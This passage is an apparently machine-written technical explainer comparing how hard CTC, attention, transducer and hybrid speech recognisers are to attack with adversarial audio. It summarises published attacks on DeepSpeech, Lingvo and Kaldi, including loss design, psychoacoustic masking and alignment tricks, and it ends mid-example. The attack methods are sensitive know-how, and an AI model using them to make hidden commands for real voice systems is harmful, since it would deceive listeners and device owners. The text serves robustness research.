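# How hard are CTC, attention-based, transducer and hybrid speech recognisers to attack?

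## How do the four kinds of speech recogniser work, and how is an attack on them measured?

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Phones, smart speakers and dictation programs use it, and almost all current systems rely on a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters) that developers set by training it on recordings with known transcripts. A small, carefully computed change to a neural network's input can produce a badly wrong output, even when a person notices little or no difference. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In speech recognition, the change is usually faint noise added to a recording, and the wrong output can be a whole sentence that the attacker chose beforehand.

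Research on attacks has concentrated on four designs of speech recogniser. The oldest, the hybrid system, combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences that speech engineers relied on long before deep learning. The other three drop the hidden Markov model and train one network to map sound to text. Graves et al. (2006) introduced CTC in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, and Graves (2012) extended it into the transducer in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. In *Listen, Attend and Spell*, Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015) trained an attention encoder-decoder, a type of model that came from machine translation, to output letters directly from speech. Whether one of the four is harder to attack than the others depends on what each computes and on what a researcher counts as a successful attack.

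### From a recording to a row of vectors

*End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "see" as its running example. If a recording of the word lasts 0.24 seconds, its waveform is a list of 3,840 numbers at the common rate of 16,000 samples per second. In a first stage called the front end, most recognisers cut this list into short overlapping windows, called frames, and describe each frame by the energy it contains at different pitches. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2021) used 25-millisecond frames that start 10 milliseconds apart, with 80 energy values per frame, which would turn "see" into about 24 frames.

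In the three end-to-end designs, a network called the encoder then turns the frames into a shorter sequence of vectors. The encoder of Chan and colleagues shortens the sequence eightfold; a fourfold reduction would leave "see" with six vectors, h₁ to h₆. Some encoders compute each vector using only the sound up to that moment, while others also use later sound, so even h₁ can depend on the end of the recording. The second kind helps an attacker, because noise at one point can change the vectors both before and after it.

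CTC models, attention models and transducers can share the same encoder, and in the experiments of Lu and colleagues they did. What separates them is the step from h₁…h₆ to the letters s, e, e. The difficulty in that step is one of alignment: there are six vectors and three letters, and nobody has marked which vector belongs to which letter. (Real systems often output pieces of words instead of letters. The general term for either is "token".)

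### CTC

A CTC model gives every vector a label of its own. The label is either a token or a special "blank", which stands for no output. For each vector the model computes a probability for every possible label, and a row of six labels is an alignment. Two operations, in this order, turn an alignment into text: merge neighbouring labels that are identical, then delete the blanks. With a dash for the blank:

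s s e – e e → s e – e → s e e

Without the blank in the fourth place, the row would be s s e e e e and would collapse to "se", because the merging step treats a double letter the same as one long letter.

Many alignments collapse to the same text. For "see" over six vectors there are 28 of them, and the probability of the transcript is the sum of all their probabilities:

P(y | x) = Σ over alignments a of y: ∏ₜ P(aₜ | hₜ)

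Here x is the recording, y is the transcript, and aₜ is the label at position t. Each alignment contributes a product of six factors, one per vector. A recording of normal length has too many alignments to list, so dynamic programming computes the sum efficiently by building it up from partial alignments.

In the formula, the label at position t depends only on hₜ, and therefore only on the audio. A high probability for "s" at the first position does not change the probability of "e" at the third. Prabhavalkar and colleagues call this a strong independence assumption, and it is the usual explanation for why CTC without a separate language model tends to be less accurate than its successors. An attacker therefore needs the sound itself to support each position of the target sentence, because the letters already produced give no help. The encoder softens this somewhat, since a vector that summarises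 a second or more of sound carries information about neighbouring words, but that information still comes from the audio.

### Attention encoder-decoders

An attention encoder-decoder outputs the transcript one token at a time and assigns no labels to individual vectors. The probability of a transcript is a product over its tokens:

P(y | x) = ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x)

For "see", the product has four factors: the probability of "s" given the recording, of the first "e" given the recording and "s", of the second "e" given the recording and "se", and of an end marker given the recording and "see". The model does not sum over alignments.

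The decoder, the second half of the model, holds a state that summarises the tokens so far. At each step it compares this state with each of the vectors h₁…h₆ and turns the six resulting scores into weights that add up to one. It then calculates the next token's probabilities from the state and the weighted average of the vectors, called the context vector. In LAS, the system of Chan and colleagues, after training these weights usually concentrated on a few vectors and moved through the recording roughly from start to end, although the design did not require this.

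In an attention-based recogniser, each output token depends on all the audio and on all earlier tokens. Chan and colleagues illustrate the dependence on earlier tokens with a recording of "triple a", for which LAS ranked both "triple a" and "aaa" among its best candidates. Once the decoder has started one spelling, it can continue it consistently. A CTC model may have trouble producing both, since its labels cannot depend on which spelling it has started.

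Prabhavalkar and colleagues report that, even without an attack, attention models can do very poorly on long or noisy recordings, mainly because they have too much flexibility in aligning text with sound. The attention weights also don't have to cover the whole recording. Transcription stops when the decoder outputs its end marker, even if the later vectors received no weight.

### Transducers

Like CTC, the transducer uses explicit alignments, but its predictions also depend on earlier tokens. It has an encoder, as CTC and attention-based models do, and a prediction network that summarises the tokens output so far in a vector. In Graves's original version, the model adds the two networks' scores and normalises the result into probabilities for the next symbol.

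The blank changes its meaning here. In a transducer it is the instruction to move on to the next vector, and before it comes the model may output any number of tokens, including none. One valid alignment of "see" with six vectors is:

– s – – e – e – –

The model outputs no token at the first vector, "s" at the second, no token at the third, "e" at both the fourth and fifth, and no token at the sixth. The output always contains one blank per vector and one symbol per token, so here it has six blanks and three letters, or nine symbols.

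Graves pictures the alignments as paths through a grid with time along one side and tokens along the other. A blank is a step to the right, a token a step up. Every path starts in the corner where no time has passed and no token is out, and finishes in the opposite corner. The probability of the transcript is the sum over all paths, of which "see" has 56:

P(y | x) = Σ over grid paths a: ∏ₖ P(aₖ | hₜ, y₁, …, yᵤ)

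In each factor, t and u are the column and row the path has reached before its k-th step. As with CTC, one sweep over the grid is enough to compute the total, because the probability of reaching a point is the probability of arriving from the left with a blank plus the probability of arriving from below with a token.

A transducer's output at a given moment depends on the audio and the earlier tokens, but not on when those tokens appeared. According to Prabhavalkar and colleagues, developers have replaced large prediction networks with a lookup table over the last few tokens, which suggests that most of the model's power comes from the encoder. A transducer may therefore behave more like CTC than its formula implies.

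### Hybrid systems

A hybrid system splits the work among parts that engineers build separately. A pronunciation lexicon lists "see" as two speech sounds, S and a long EE. Each sound corresponds to a short chain of states in a hidden Markov model; at every frame the model is in one state, and at the next frame it either stays there or moves on. A neural network scores how well each frame fits each state. *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition*, a 2017 paper on such acoustic models, puts the number of states in modern systems at the order of 1,000 to 10,000. Finally, a language model gives the probability of the word sequence before any sound comes in. The system looks for the words w with the highest combined score:

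score(w) = [ max over state paths s of w: ∏ₜ p(xₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) ] · p(w)^κ

The bracket is the acoustic part, where xₜ stands for the features of frame t. *Towards Consistent Hybrid HMM Acoustic Modeling* (2021) derives this part from Bayes' rule. In principle the formula should sum over all state paths, as in CTC, but the standard approach uses only the best path, found with the Viterbi algorithm. The exponent κ balances the language model against the acoustics, and *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?* (2010) notes that all practical systems use such a factor.

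The network outputs the probability of a state given the frame, but the formula needs the probability of the frame given the state. Dividing the network's output by the state's overall frequency gives the right quantity, up to a factor that is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect the comparison. The division can reverse a ranking. For example, if the network gives a common state a probability of 0.5 and a rare one 0.3, and the two states make up 10% and 2% of speech, their scores after division are 5 and 15.

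The network's output for a single frame depends only on the audio, as in CTC. The transcript also depends on earlier words, through the language model p(w), and on the lexicon, which lists the only words it can contain. For example, "sea" and "see" have the same two sounds, so at the same pace they get the same acoustic score and only the language model can separate them. *An Asynchronous WFST-Based Decoder For Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) describes how Kaldi, an open-source toolkit for hybrid systems, combines the hidden Markov model, the phonetic context, the lexicon and the grammar in a single search graph.

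Some papers also use "hybrid" for joint CTC/attention models, which have no hidden Markov model. These models have a CTC output and an attention decoder on the same encoder. They are trained on a weighted sum of the two losses, and may add the two scores when choosing a transcript.

### Choosing one transcript

All four formulas score a given transcript. A recogniser cannot feasibly score every possible transcript to find the best one, so it searches approximately.

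Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol at each step and never revises it. In CTC, it picks the most probable label at each position and then collapses the sequence. This is fast and often good enough, but it can miss the most probable transcript. For example, suppose a CTC model has two positions and gives 0.4 to "a" and 0.6 to the blank at each. The most probable alignment is two blanks, with a probability of 0.36, so greedy decoding outputs an empty transcript. But the three alignments that collapse to "a" have probabilities of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24, which add up to 0.64, so "a" is the most probable transcript.

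Beam search keeps several partial transcripts, extends each one, discards all but the best few, and repeats. Chan and colleagues kept 32 and found no significant benefit beyond 16. Attention decoders usually compare and discard candidates after each token, while CTC, transducer and hybrid decoders typically do so after each frame. Researchers call these last three time-synchronous because their alignments always have to account for every frame in order.

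In an attention-based recogniser, two candidate transcripts with the same number of tokens may cover very different stretches of the recording. Prabhavalkar and colleagues describe how this can lead the search to pick transcripts that are far too short or too long, and developers add length limits or length bonuses to prevent this. A time-synchronous decoder cannot end early. It leaves out the second half of a recording only if blanks or silence are more probable than speech at every frame of that half.

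Beam search can also use an external language model, even in designs that do not need one. The simplest method adds the weighted logarithm of the language model's probability to the recogniser's own score. LAS was also tested with a variant that only re-ranks the finished candidates, which lowered the word error rate (roughly, the share of words the system gets wrong) from 14.1% to 10.3% on Google voice searches.

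### The attacker's problem

Most comparisons of architectures use white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the complete model, including its parameters. This assumption is generous to the attacker because the aim is to measure how weak a model is when nothing hides its weaknesses. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the transcript in advance, and untargeted if any wrong transcript will do.

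In its common form the targeted problem reads:

minimise ℓ(x + d, y′) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The perturbation d is a list of numbers as long as the recording x, added to it sample by sample. The target transcript is y′, and ε is the limit on the size of d. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of P(y′ | x + d). Developers minimise this kind of loss in training by adjusting the model's parameters, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the sound. Lu and colleagues used the CTC loss against CTC, the transducer loss against the transducer and the cross-entropy loss against the attention model. An attack on a hybrid system also needs an alignment between the target sentence and the recording. In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) first computed the best alignment, then pushed the network's output towards it frame by frame.

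The attacker solves the problem using the gradient of the loss. For each of the thousands of samples in the waveform, the gradient gives whether a tiny increase or decrease would lower the loss, and how steeply. The attacker computes it by working backwards from the loss through the network and the front end to the waveform.

An attack can reach a low loss and still fail. In the two-position example above, the loss for the target "a" is −ln 0.64, about 0.45, and "a" is more probable than all other outputs combined, yet greedy decoding outputs nothing. The attention model's loss can mislead for a different reason. It takes the earlier tokens of the target as given, whereas in use the decoder continues from its own output. Chan and colleagues point out that mistakes in that output corrupt later predictions. This dependence on earlier output could hurt an attacker, since one wrong token at the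 start may spoil the rest of the target. It could equally help, because after "open the front", a decoder trained on English may need little acoustic support for "door". The loss formula alone does not show which effect is larger.

So far d belongs to one recording. This is a per-utterance perturbation, and the attacker computes a new one for each new recording. A universal perturbation has to work on any recording, including ones that did not exist when the attacker computed it. The problem then becomes a sum over a large set D of recordings:

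minimise Σ over x in D: ℓ(x + d, y′), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

A universal attack is much harder than a per-utterance one, because one fixed noise has to override every possible sentence. Lu and colleagues tested whether a perturbation computed for one recording would also work on others. They computed five such perturbations against an attention model, with an empty transcript as the target, and applied them to recordings from the LibriSpeech test sets. On average, the perturbations worked on 0.7% of the cleaner recordings and 2.7% of the more difficult ones. A ranking of architectures under one kind of attack is therefore no evidence for their ranking under the other.

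### PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) sets a limit on the size of the perturbation beforehand. The attacker starts from a perturbation of zero or a small random one, computes the gradient and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the step takes the perturbation over the limit, a projection brings it back. When the limit applies to the loudest sample, the projection cuts every sample that exceeds ε down to ε. When it applies to the total energy, the projection scales down the whole perturbation. The attacker then repeats the cycle. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran 100 cycles of the untargeted form, which has no target transcript and instead raises the loss on the true one.

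Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, who attacked the CTC recogniser DeepSpeech, wanted the quietest perturbation that produces exactly the target. Stated like this, the problem suits gradient methods badly, because the condition "the output equals the target" is either true or false and gives no direction for improvement. They replaced it with a compromise:

minimise ‖d‖² + c · ℓ(x + d, y′), subject to loudness of d ≤ τ

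The first term keeps the perturbation small, the second pulls the output towards the target, and the constant c sets the exchange rate between them. The attack then proceeds in rounds:

1. Start with a high loudness limit τ and run gradient descent, for up to 5,000 iterations, until the recogniser outputs the target.
2. Lower τ and continue from the perturbation found so far.
3. Stop when no perturbation under the current limit works, and keep the last one that did.

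PGD shows how much damage is possible at a given loudness, while the Carlini-Wagner attack shows how loud the perturbation must be to achieve a given result. "Harder to attack" can therefore mean that fewer attacks succeed at the same loudness or that the same success requires a louder perturbation, and the two measures may not rank models in the same order.

### Did the attack work?

Suppose a speaker says "please call my sister tonight" and the attacker's target is "open the front door". Three measures are in use.

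The success rate is the share of recordings that the recogniser transcribes exactly as the target. Carlini and Wagner allow no misspellings or extra characters. The other two measures are word error rates (WER). A word error rate is the number of words that must be substituted, deleted or inserted to turn the reference sentence into the output, divided by the number of words in the reference. Target WER uses the attacker's sentence as the reference, so a low value means that the attack worked. Ground-truth WER uses what the speaker said, so a high value means that the transcript is inaccurate.

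| Output under attack | Success | Target WER | Ground-truth WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| open the front door | yes | 0% | 100% |
| open the front floor | no | 25% | 100% |
| please call my sister to night | no | 150% | 40% |

The attack in the second row counts as a complete failure by success rate, even though the output contains three of the attacker's four words. The third row has a ground-truth WER of 40%, but any reader would understand the message. (WER can exceed 100%, as in the 150% entry, because insertions count as errors.) Lu and colleagues make a similar point against untargeted attacks on speech recognisers, which can cause a high error rate through misspellings and stray words while leaving much of the meaning intact. A high ground-truth WER shows disruption, but it is weak evidence that an attacker could make the same model output a chosen sentence.

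Target WER also can't be calculated for attacks meant to make the recogniser output an empty transcript, because it divides by the number of words in the reference, which is zero. The success rate is the natural measure for these attacks.

### How loud is the perturbation?

Any recogniser will fail if the noise is loud enough, so an attack's success rate means little without a measure of the noise's loudness. Researchers use two such measures, both in decibels. A higher value means louder noise on one and quieter noise on the other.

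Peak distortion compares the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the recording:

peak distortion = 20 log₁₀(max |d| / max |x|)

The decibel value is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the recording, and lower values are better for the attacker. At −30 dB, the perturbation's peak is 10^(−30/20), or about 0.032, times the recording's. At +6 dB, it is about twice the recording's.

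The signal-to-noise ratio compares the energy of the whole recording with that of the whole perturbation:

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖d‖)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared samples. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation, and 20 dB is an amplitude ratio of 10 to 1. The formula printed by Olivier and Raj has the 20 inside the logarithm, but the limits they derive from it agree with the version above. As rough guides, they suggest 20 dB for noise that does not disturb comprehension and 30 to 40 dB for noise that listeners do not notice, but they warn that human hearing does not follow such norms closely.

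Changing the sign of a peak distortion does not give the SNR. For example, one second of speech might have a typical (root-mean-square) sample a tenth as large as its loudest. If the perturbation is a click, a single sample as high as the recording's peak, its peak distortion is 0 dB and the SNR is about 22 dB. If it is a steady hiss with every sample at −30 dB relative to that peak, the SNR is only 10 dB. The hiss is therefore much quieter than the click by peak distortion but louder by SNR.

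## What did it take to attack DeepSpeech and Lingvo?

In early 2018 Carlini and Wagner made Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser, transcribe recordings as arbitrary sentences. An earlier attack on a CTC model, *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017), had worked only towards phrases that sounded like the original speech. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) made Google's Lingvo transcribe recordings as arbitrary sentences too. Lingvo's recogniser follows the LAS design, so it has an attention decoder. The DeepSpeech and Lingvo papers both report a success rate of 100%, but the two attacks differ at almost every step, so the equal rates don't show that CTC and attention are equally hard to attack.

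### The attack on DeepSpeech

DeepSpeech splits a recording into 50 frames per second and gives a probability for each letter, the space and the blank at every frame. Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech collection, and randomly picked ten wrong transcripts as targets for each, making 1,000 pairs. They fed the altered audio to the model as a file, without playing it through a loudspeaker.

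The attack needs a gradient for each audio sample, so it has to differentiate through the front end, which processes the audio before it reaches the network. In DeepSpeech, the front end computes a mel-frequency cepstrum (a compact description of the energy at different pitches), and earlier researchers had found this step difficult to optimise through. Code that Carlini and Wagner later released for a newer version of DeepSpeech shows one way to do it. The code rebuilds the whole feature computation, from overlapping windows of 512 samples to the final coefficients, using differentiable operations. The attacker can then compute the gradient of the loss for every sample and adjust all the samples together, whereas previous work on hidden voice commands built its audio one frame at a time.

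Carlini and Wagner care about the loudest sample of the perturbation, but an optimiser that minimises it directly tends to oscillate around a solution without settling. Their objective therefore has an energy term and a separate limit on loudness. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size to each variable. One adversarial recording took about an hour to make on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per recording when the card worked on ten at once.

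The attack succeeded on all 1,000 pairs, with a mean peak distortion of −31 dB, which Carlini and Wagner compare to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval runs from −45 dB to −15 dB, or about 0.6% to 18% of the recording's peak, so some pairs were far harder to attack than others on the same model.

Part of the spread comes from length. Each additional character in the target required about 0.1 dB more distortion, so a target 40 characters longer would need a peak roughly 1.6 times as high. Longer source recordings were easier to attack, and the two effects seemed to cancel out, although Carlini and Wagner could not confirm this statistically. They explain the second effect by saying that deleting speech is easier than creating it. They could turn any recording into an empty transcript at less than −45 dB. In a long recording, the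 attacker can silence the sounds that do not fit and keep a subsequence close to the target, whereas in a short one the attacker has to create the missing characters. Five-second clips of classical music contain no speech to reuse. Attacking them took 20,000 steps, compared with at most 5,000 for speech, and a mean distortion of −20 dB.

### A loss that ignores letters already won

Minimising the CTC loss makes the target transcript more probable than the attacker needs. The loss reaches zero only when the target has a probability of 1, but the recogniser outputs the target as soon as its search ranks it above every other transcript. In an example that Carlini and Wagner plot, the transcript was correct only when the loss was below 10, and a loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Reducing the loss after the attack has succeeded makes the perturbation louder than necessary.

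Carlini and Wagner illustrate the waste with a target "ABCD" and a model that already outputs "ABCX". The only change required is from X to D, but an optimiser that minimises the CTC loss will also make the A more like an A. They designed a second loss to avoid this. For one frame with the desired label a, it is

ℓ = max( highest score of any other label − score of a, 0 )

If a leads, the loss is zero and the optimiser leaves that frame alone. If a has a score of 0.2 and the leading label has 0.5, the loss is 0.3 and the optimiser works on that gap. (The formula as they print it subtracts the scores in the opposite order, which would penalise the frames where a already leads. The version here follows their description.)

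A loss for each frame requires a desired label for each frame, and CTC leaves the alignment open. Trying all alignments would take far too long. Carlini and Wagner solved this in two steps:

1. Run the first attack with the CTC loss until it succeeds, then read off the most probable label at every frame. This row of labels is an alignment of the target that the model has already shown it can produce.
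2. Fix the alignment and start again from the perturbation found in step 1, now with the new loss summed over the frames.

They also gave each frame its own constant c for the trade-off between quietness and success, because some characters are harder to produce than others. With a single constant, the hardest character determines the value for the whole sentence.

On the same 100 clips, the mean distortion fell from −31 dB to −38 dB, which cuts the perturbation's peak by more than half. The gain holds only for greedy decoding, because under beam search the output often came close to the target without matching it. Both runs used the same recogniser, so the whole 7 dB comes from the loss the attacker chose and the decoder the attack was built for.

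### The attack on Lingvo

Qin and colleagues instead criticised the first attack for being audible. Limiting the noise's peak keeps it faint but spreads it evenly over the recording, including the quiet passages where listeners notice it most. They wanted to put the noise where the speech would cover it, even if it was louder there.

Their method relies on frequency masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. For each window of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds), they computed the energy at every frequency and looked for maskers, which are peaks that would be audible in silence and are the strongest among nearby frequencies. Each masker hides other sounds up to a certain level, which is highest near its own frequency and falls off on both sides. Combining the effects of all maskers with the limit of hearing in silence gives a masking threshold θ(k) for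 each frequency k. A perturbation that stays below θ everywhere should be inaudible.

The attack minimises

ℓ_net(x + d, y′) + α · ℓ_mask

where ℓ_net is the cross-entropy loss on the target sentence and ℓ_mask is the average over all frequencies of max(level of d at k − θ(k), 0). A perturbation 6 dB above the threshold at some frequency adds to the penalty there, and one that is 5 dB below adds nothing. It has the same shape as Carlini and Wagner's second loss, which also stops pushing once a condition holds, but here the condition concerns the listener's ear.

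Qin and colleagues split the attack into two stages because minimising both terms from the start did not work well. It is hard to push a large perturbation under the threshold while also fooling the network.

The first stage ignores masking and runs for 1,000 steps. Initially, no sample of the perturbation may exceed 2,000, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is about 32,768. Every ten steps the attacker runs the recogniser, and if it outputs the target, the limit drops to 80% of its current value, or of the perturbation's current peak if that is lower. This amounts to PGD with a shrinking limit. Carlini and Wagner's released code also uses the ten-step check and the factor of 0.8.

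The second stage runs for 4,000 steps, removing the limit on the peak and adding the masking penalty with a weight α that starts at 0.05. Every 20 steps, α rises by a fifth if the recogniser still outputs the target, which puts more weight on hiding the noise. Every 50 steps, α falls by a fifth if the recogniser no longer outputs the target. Checking for failure less often gives the attack time to recover.

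Qin and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks on which Lingvo's recogniser was also trained, and paired each with another sentence from the clean test set as its target. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, with a target WER of 0%. On the unaltered recordings, the same model had a WER of 4.47% and got only 58.6% of the sentences completely right. Lingvo transcribed the attacker's sentences more reliably than the speakers' own because the attacker, unlike a speaker, has thousands of steps to correct whatever the model still gets wrong.

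### What listeners heard

To test whether people could hear the perturbations, Qin and colleagues also attacked 100 of the 1,000 recordings with Carlini and Wagner's method, using the same targets. That method also reached 100% on Lingvo. Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 people online and gave each one of three listening tests, with 20 tasks done on headphones.

| Question | Clean recording | Qin and colleagues' attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
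|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any noise in this clip? (share of yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of two clips is the more natural? (share choosing the clean one) | 50% by chance | 66% | 82% |
| Are the clean clip and this one identical? (share of yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

In the first test, the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, so the noise was practically absent for someone who heard a single recording without the original. Listeners who had both versions chose the clean one two times out of three, well above chance, so "imperceptible" in the paper's title is somewhat too strong. The earlier attack's 66% in the first test also shows that noise with a low peak can still be audible.

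The attacks on DeepSpeech and Lingvo needed a clean digital path to the model, and their 100% scores come from that setting, which is the easiest for the attacker. On DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations stopped working after playback through the air or the addition of a small amount of random noise. To withstand noise at −30 dB, they had to be about 10 dB louder, and to withstand MP3 compression, about 15 dB louder. On Lingvo, both attacks fell to 0% when Qin and colleagues passed the audio through simulated rooms. A version that they optimised over many random rooms succeeded in 63 to 65% of cases, but every listener noticed the noise.

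### Supplied tokens and the decoder's own

The cross-entropy loss used against Lingvo conditions each token on the target's earlier tokens, although the decoder will have to produce those tokens itself. Qin and colleagues do not discuss this. The attention loss in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) also conditions each token on the earlier tokens of a reference sentence.

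If the target is "open the front door" and each token is a whole word, the decoder must produce four words and an end marker. One perturbation might give "open" a probability of 0.45 at the first step, behind "please" at 0.5, and give each of the four later tokens 0.99. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of the product of the five probabilities, is about 0.84. A greedy decoder chooses "please", and the four later probabilities no longer apply, because they were calculated with "open" as the first word. Another perturbation might give every target token 0.6. Its loss is about 2.55, three times as high, but the decoder outputs the target correctly.

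In a CTC model, each frame's label depends only on the audio, so a wrong label at one frame makes one letter of the transcript wrong and leaves the rest of the target intact. An attention decoder can lose the entire sentence if the first token is wrong. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) points out that a targeted attack that fails to produce its target phrase may still change the transcript severely, in which case it still disrupts recognition.

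The mismatch between the supplied tokens and the decoder's own does not protect the model, however. If the first target token is the most probable one at the first step, a greedy decoder outputs it, and the second step starts from the same prefix that the attacker supplied. The same holds for every later step, so the decoder outputs the whole target if each target token is the most probable at its step. A loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) guarantees this, because the target as a whole then has a probability above one half, and so must each token probability in the product. The CTC loss gives no such guarantee for greedy decoding. In the two-frame example above, the target had a probability of 0.64, but greedy decoding still returned an empty transcript.

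Supplying the target's tokens also helps during the optimisation. At the start of an attack the model still outputs the original sentence, so a loss conditioned on that output would measure how well "door" follows "please call my". When the loss is conditioned on the target's words, each term uses the right context from the first step, and the optimiser can work on the whole sentence at once.

Developers face the same mismatch between supplied and self-generated tokens in training. Chan and colleagues first trained LAS with the correct earlier characters always supplied. When they replaced 10% of them with characters sampled from the model's own predictions, the word error rate on clean voice searches dropped from 16.2% to 14.1%. So the mismatch noticeably reduces a recogniser's accuracy on ordinary speech. An attacker is better placed, because an attacker doesn't have to rely on the loss.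 Qin and colleagues ran the decoder without supplied tokens every few steps and judged success only by its output.

### How much text fits into a recording

CTC puts a hard limit on the attacker's target. As Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, explains, several frames can share one symbol but one frame cannot hold two, so the output can never have more symbols than the input has frames. A double letter costs an extra frame for its blank. The shortest recording that can carry a given target therefore has

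frames = symbols in the target + pairs of identical neighbours

"Open the front door" has 19 characters, including the spaces, and one double letter, so DeepSpeech needs at least 20 frames, or 0.4 seconds of audio, to output it. No perturbation, however loud, can make DeepSpeech transcribe a shorter clip as this phrase. When Carlini and Wagner drew random targets, they kept only those that were theoretically possible for the recording's length.

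They also tested targets at the limit of 50 characters per second, one per frame. Such a target has only one possible alignment, so they could apply their second loss directly, without running the first attack to find the alignment. The attack still worked, at a mean distortion of −18 dB. The perturbation's peak was ten times as high as for ordinary targets, which had a mean distortion of −38 dB.

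The limit depends on the recogniser as well as on CTC. An encoder that shortens the sequence more leaves fewer positions for tokens, so the same target needs a longer recording. If the tokens are pieces of words, each position can hold several letters, which raises the limit in characters. Hannun notes that ordinary speech rarely comes near the limit, since recordings have many more frames than letters. The limit restricts an attacker mainly when the clip is very short or the target very long.

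An attention decoder has no comparable limit. Its number of steps doesn't depend on the number of encoder vectors, and it can return to the same vector any number of times. In principle, half a second of sound could be transcribed as a whole paragraph. The decoder can also stop early. Lu and colleagues show a case where it wrote the attacker's target, then the end marker, and skipped the rest of the speech.

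The Lingvo experiment leaves open whether an attacker can exploit an attention model's freedom to produce longer transcripts. Qin and colleagues chose targets of about the same length as the original sentences, because they considered it "unrealistic and overly challenging" to turn ten words into twenty. They did not measure the difficulty, but their claim is plausible. A model trained on natural speech has had no examples of twenty words spoken in the time of ten, so it may give such a transcript a low probability even though no rule excludes it. The comparison is therefore uneven, because Carlini and Wagner pushed a CTC model to its limit, while neither study looked for the point at which attacks on an attention model fail.

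### Why two scores of 100% are not a tie

| | DeepSpeech | Lingvo |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | CTC | attention |
| Recordings | 100 from Common Voice | 1,000 from LibriSpeech |
| Targets | ten per recording, chosen at random | one per recording, of similar length |
| Loss | CTC loss, then a loss per frame | cross-entropy, then a masking penalty as well |
| Maximum number of steps | 5,000 in the first attack | 1,000 + 4,000 |
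| Measure of the perturbation | peak distortion | listening tests |
| Success rate | 100% | 100% |

Both attacks start with a high limit on the perturbation's loudness and lower it only after they succeed. A 100% success rate therefore mostly means that the starting limit was high enough. If one recogniser were much harder to attack than the other, both attacks could still succeed every time, but the final perturbations would be louder for the harder one.

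The two studies did not measure distortion on a common scale. Carlini and Wagner report it in decibels and ran no listening test, while Qin and colleagues report listening tests but no peak distortion. A decibel value would be of little use for their second stage, which removes the limit on the peak. The closest comparison comes from Qin and colleagues' run of the earlier attack on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. They used roughly the same method as the attack on DeepSpeech, but needed a different loss because Lingvo has no CTC output. The mean distortion of those recordings could have been compared with the −31 dB for DeepSpeech, but they published only the success rate and the listeners' answers.

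Even with that figure, other differences would have made the two recognisers hard to compare. The recordings come from different collections, and Carlini and Wagner's results show that the length of the recording and of the target both matter. Lingvo and DeepSpeech also differ in their front ends, encoders and training data, any of which could make an attack easier or harder. The result also depends on the attack. On DeepSpeech, changing the loss made a 7 dB difference with the same model, recordings and success rate, so a gap of that size between two recognisers could simply mean that the attacker had found a better loss for one of them. Qin and colleagues declined to compare their results with Schönherr and colleagues' attack on Kaldi, a hybrid recogniser, because the systems were too different.

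## How does an attack get through a Kaldi hybrid system?

The attacks on DeepSpeech and Lingvo used a loss whose gradient could be computed from the target sentence back to the audio. In Kaldi, the Viterbi search interrupts that calculation. The neural network only scores the states of the hidden Markov model (HMM), and the search uses those scores to choose a discrete sequence of words. A tiny change to the audio almost always leaves the best path unchanged, so the attacker can't tell from the transcript how to adjust the audio.

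In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) bypassed the search by working out which state the network would have to favour at each frame for the search to return the target sentence. They then altered the audio until the network favoured those states. They had full access to the model and gave it the altered audio as a file.

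### Three words as states and frames

One of the target phrases was "winter is coming". Suppose an attacker wants to hide it in a three-second recording with a frame every 10 milliseconds, and the HMM has three states for each speech sound (its beginning, middle and end).

| Target word | Sounds | States | Frames, if all states last equally long |
|---|---|---|---|
| winter | W, IH, N, T, ER | 15 | 125 |
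| is | IH, Z | 6 | 50 |
| coming | K, AH, M, IH, NG | 15 | 125 |
| Total | 12 | 36 | 300 |

The attacker's goal is now a list of 300 states, one per frame. (Kaldi also uses different states for the same sound in different surroundings and allows silence between words, which the example leaves out.)

The equal split is only one of many possible lists. People speak at different speeds, so a state can last for one frame or many, and there are more than 10⁴⁵ ways to divide 300 frames among 36 states in order. All of these lists spell the same three words, so the attacker can pick the one that requires the least change to the sound.

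Take twelve frames meant for "is", and suppose the speaker happens to make a hissing sound in the last nine of them:

equal split: I₁ I₁ I₂ I₂ I₃ I₃ Z₁ Z₁ Z₂ Z₂ Z₃ Z₃

better fit: I₁ I₂ I₃ Z₁ Z₁ Z₁ Z₂ Z₂ Z₂ Z₃ Z₃ Z₃

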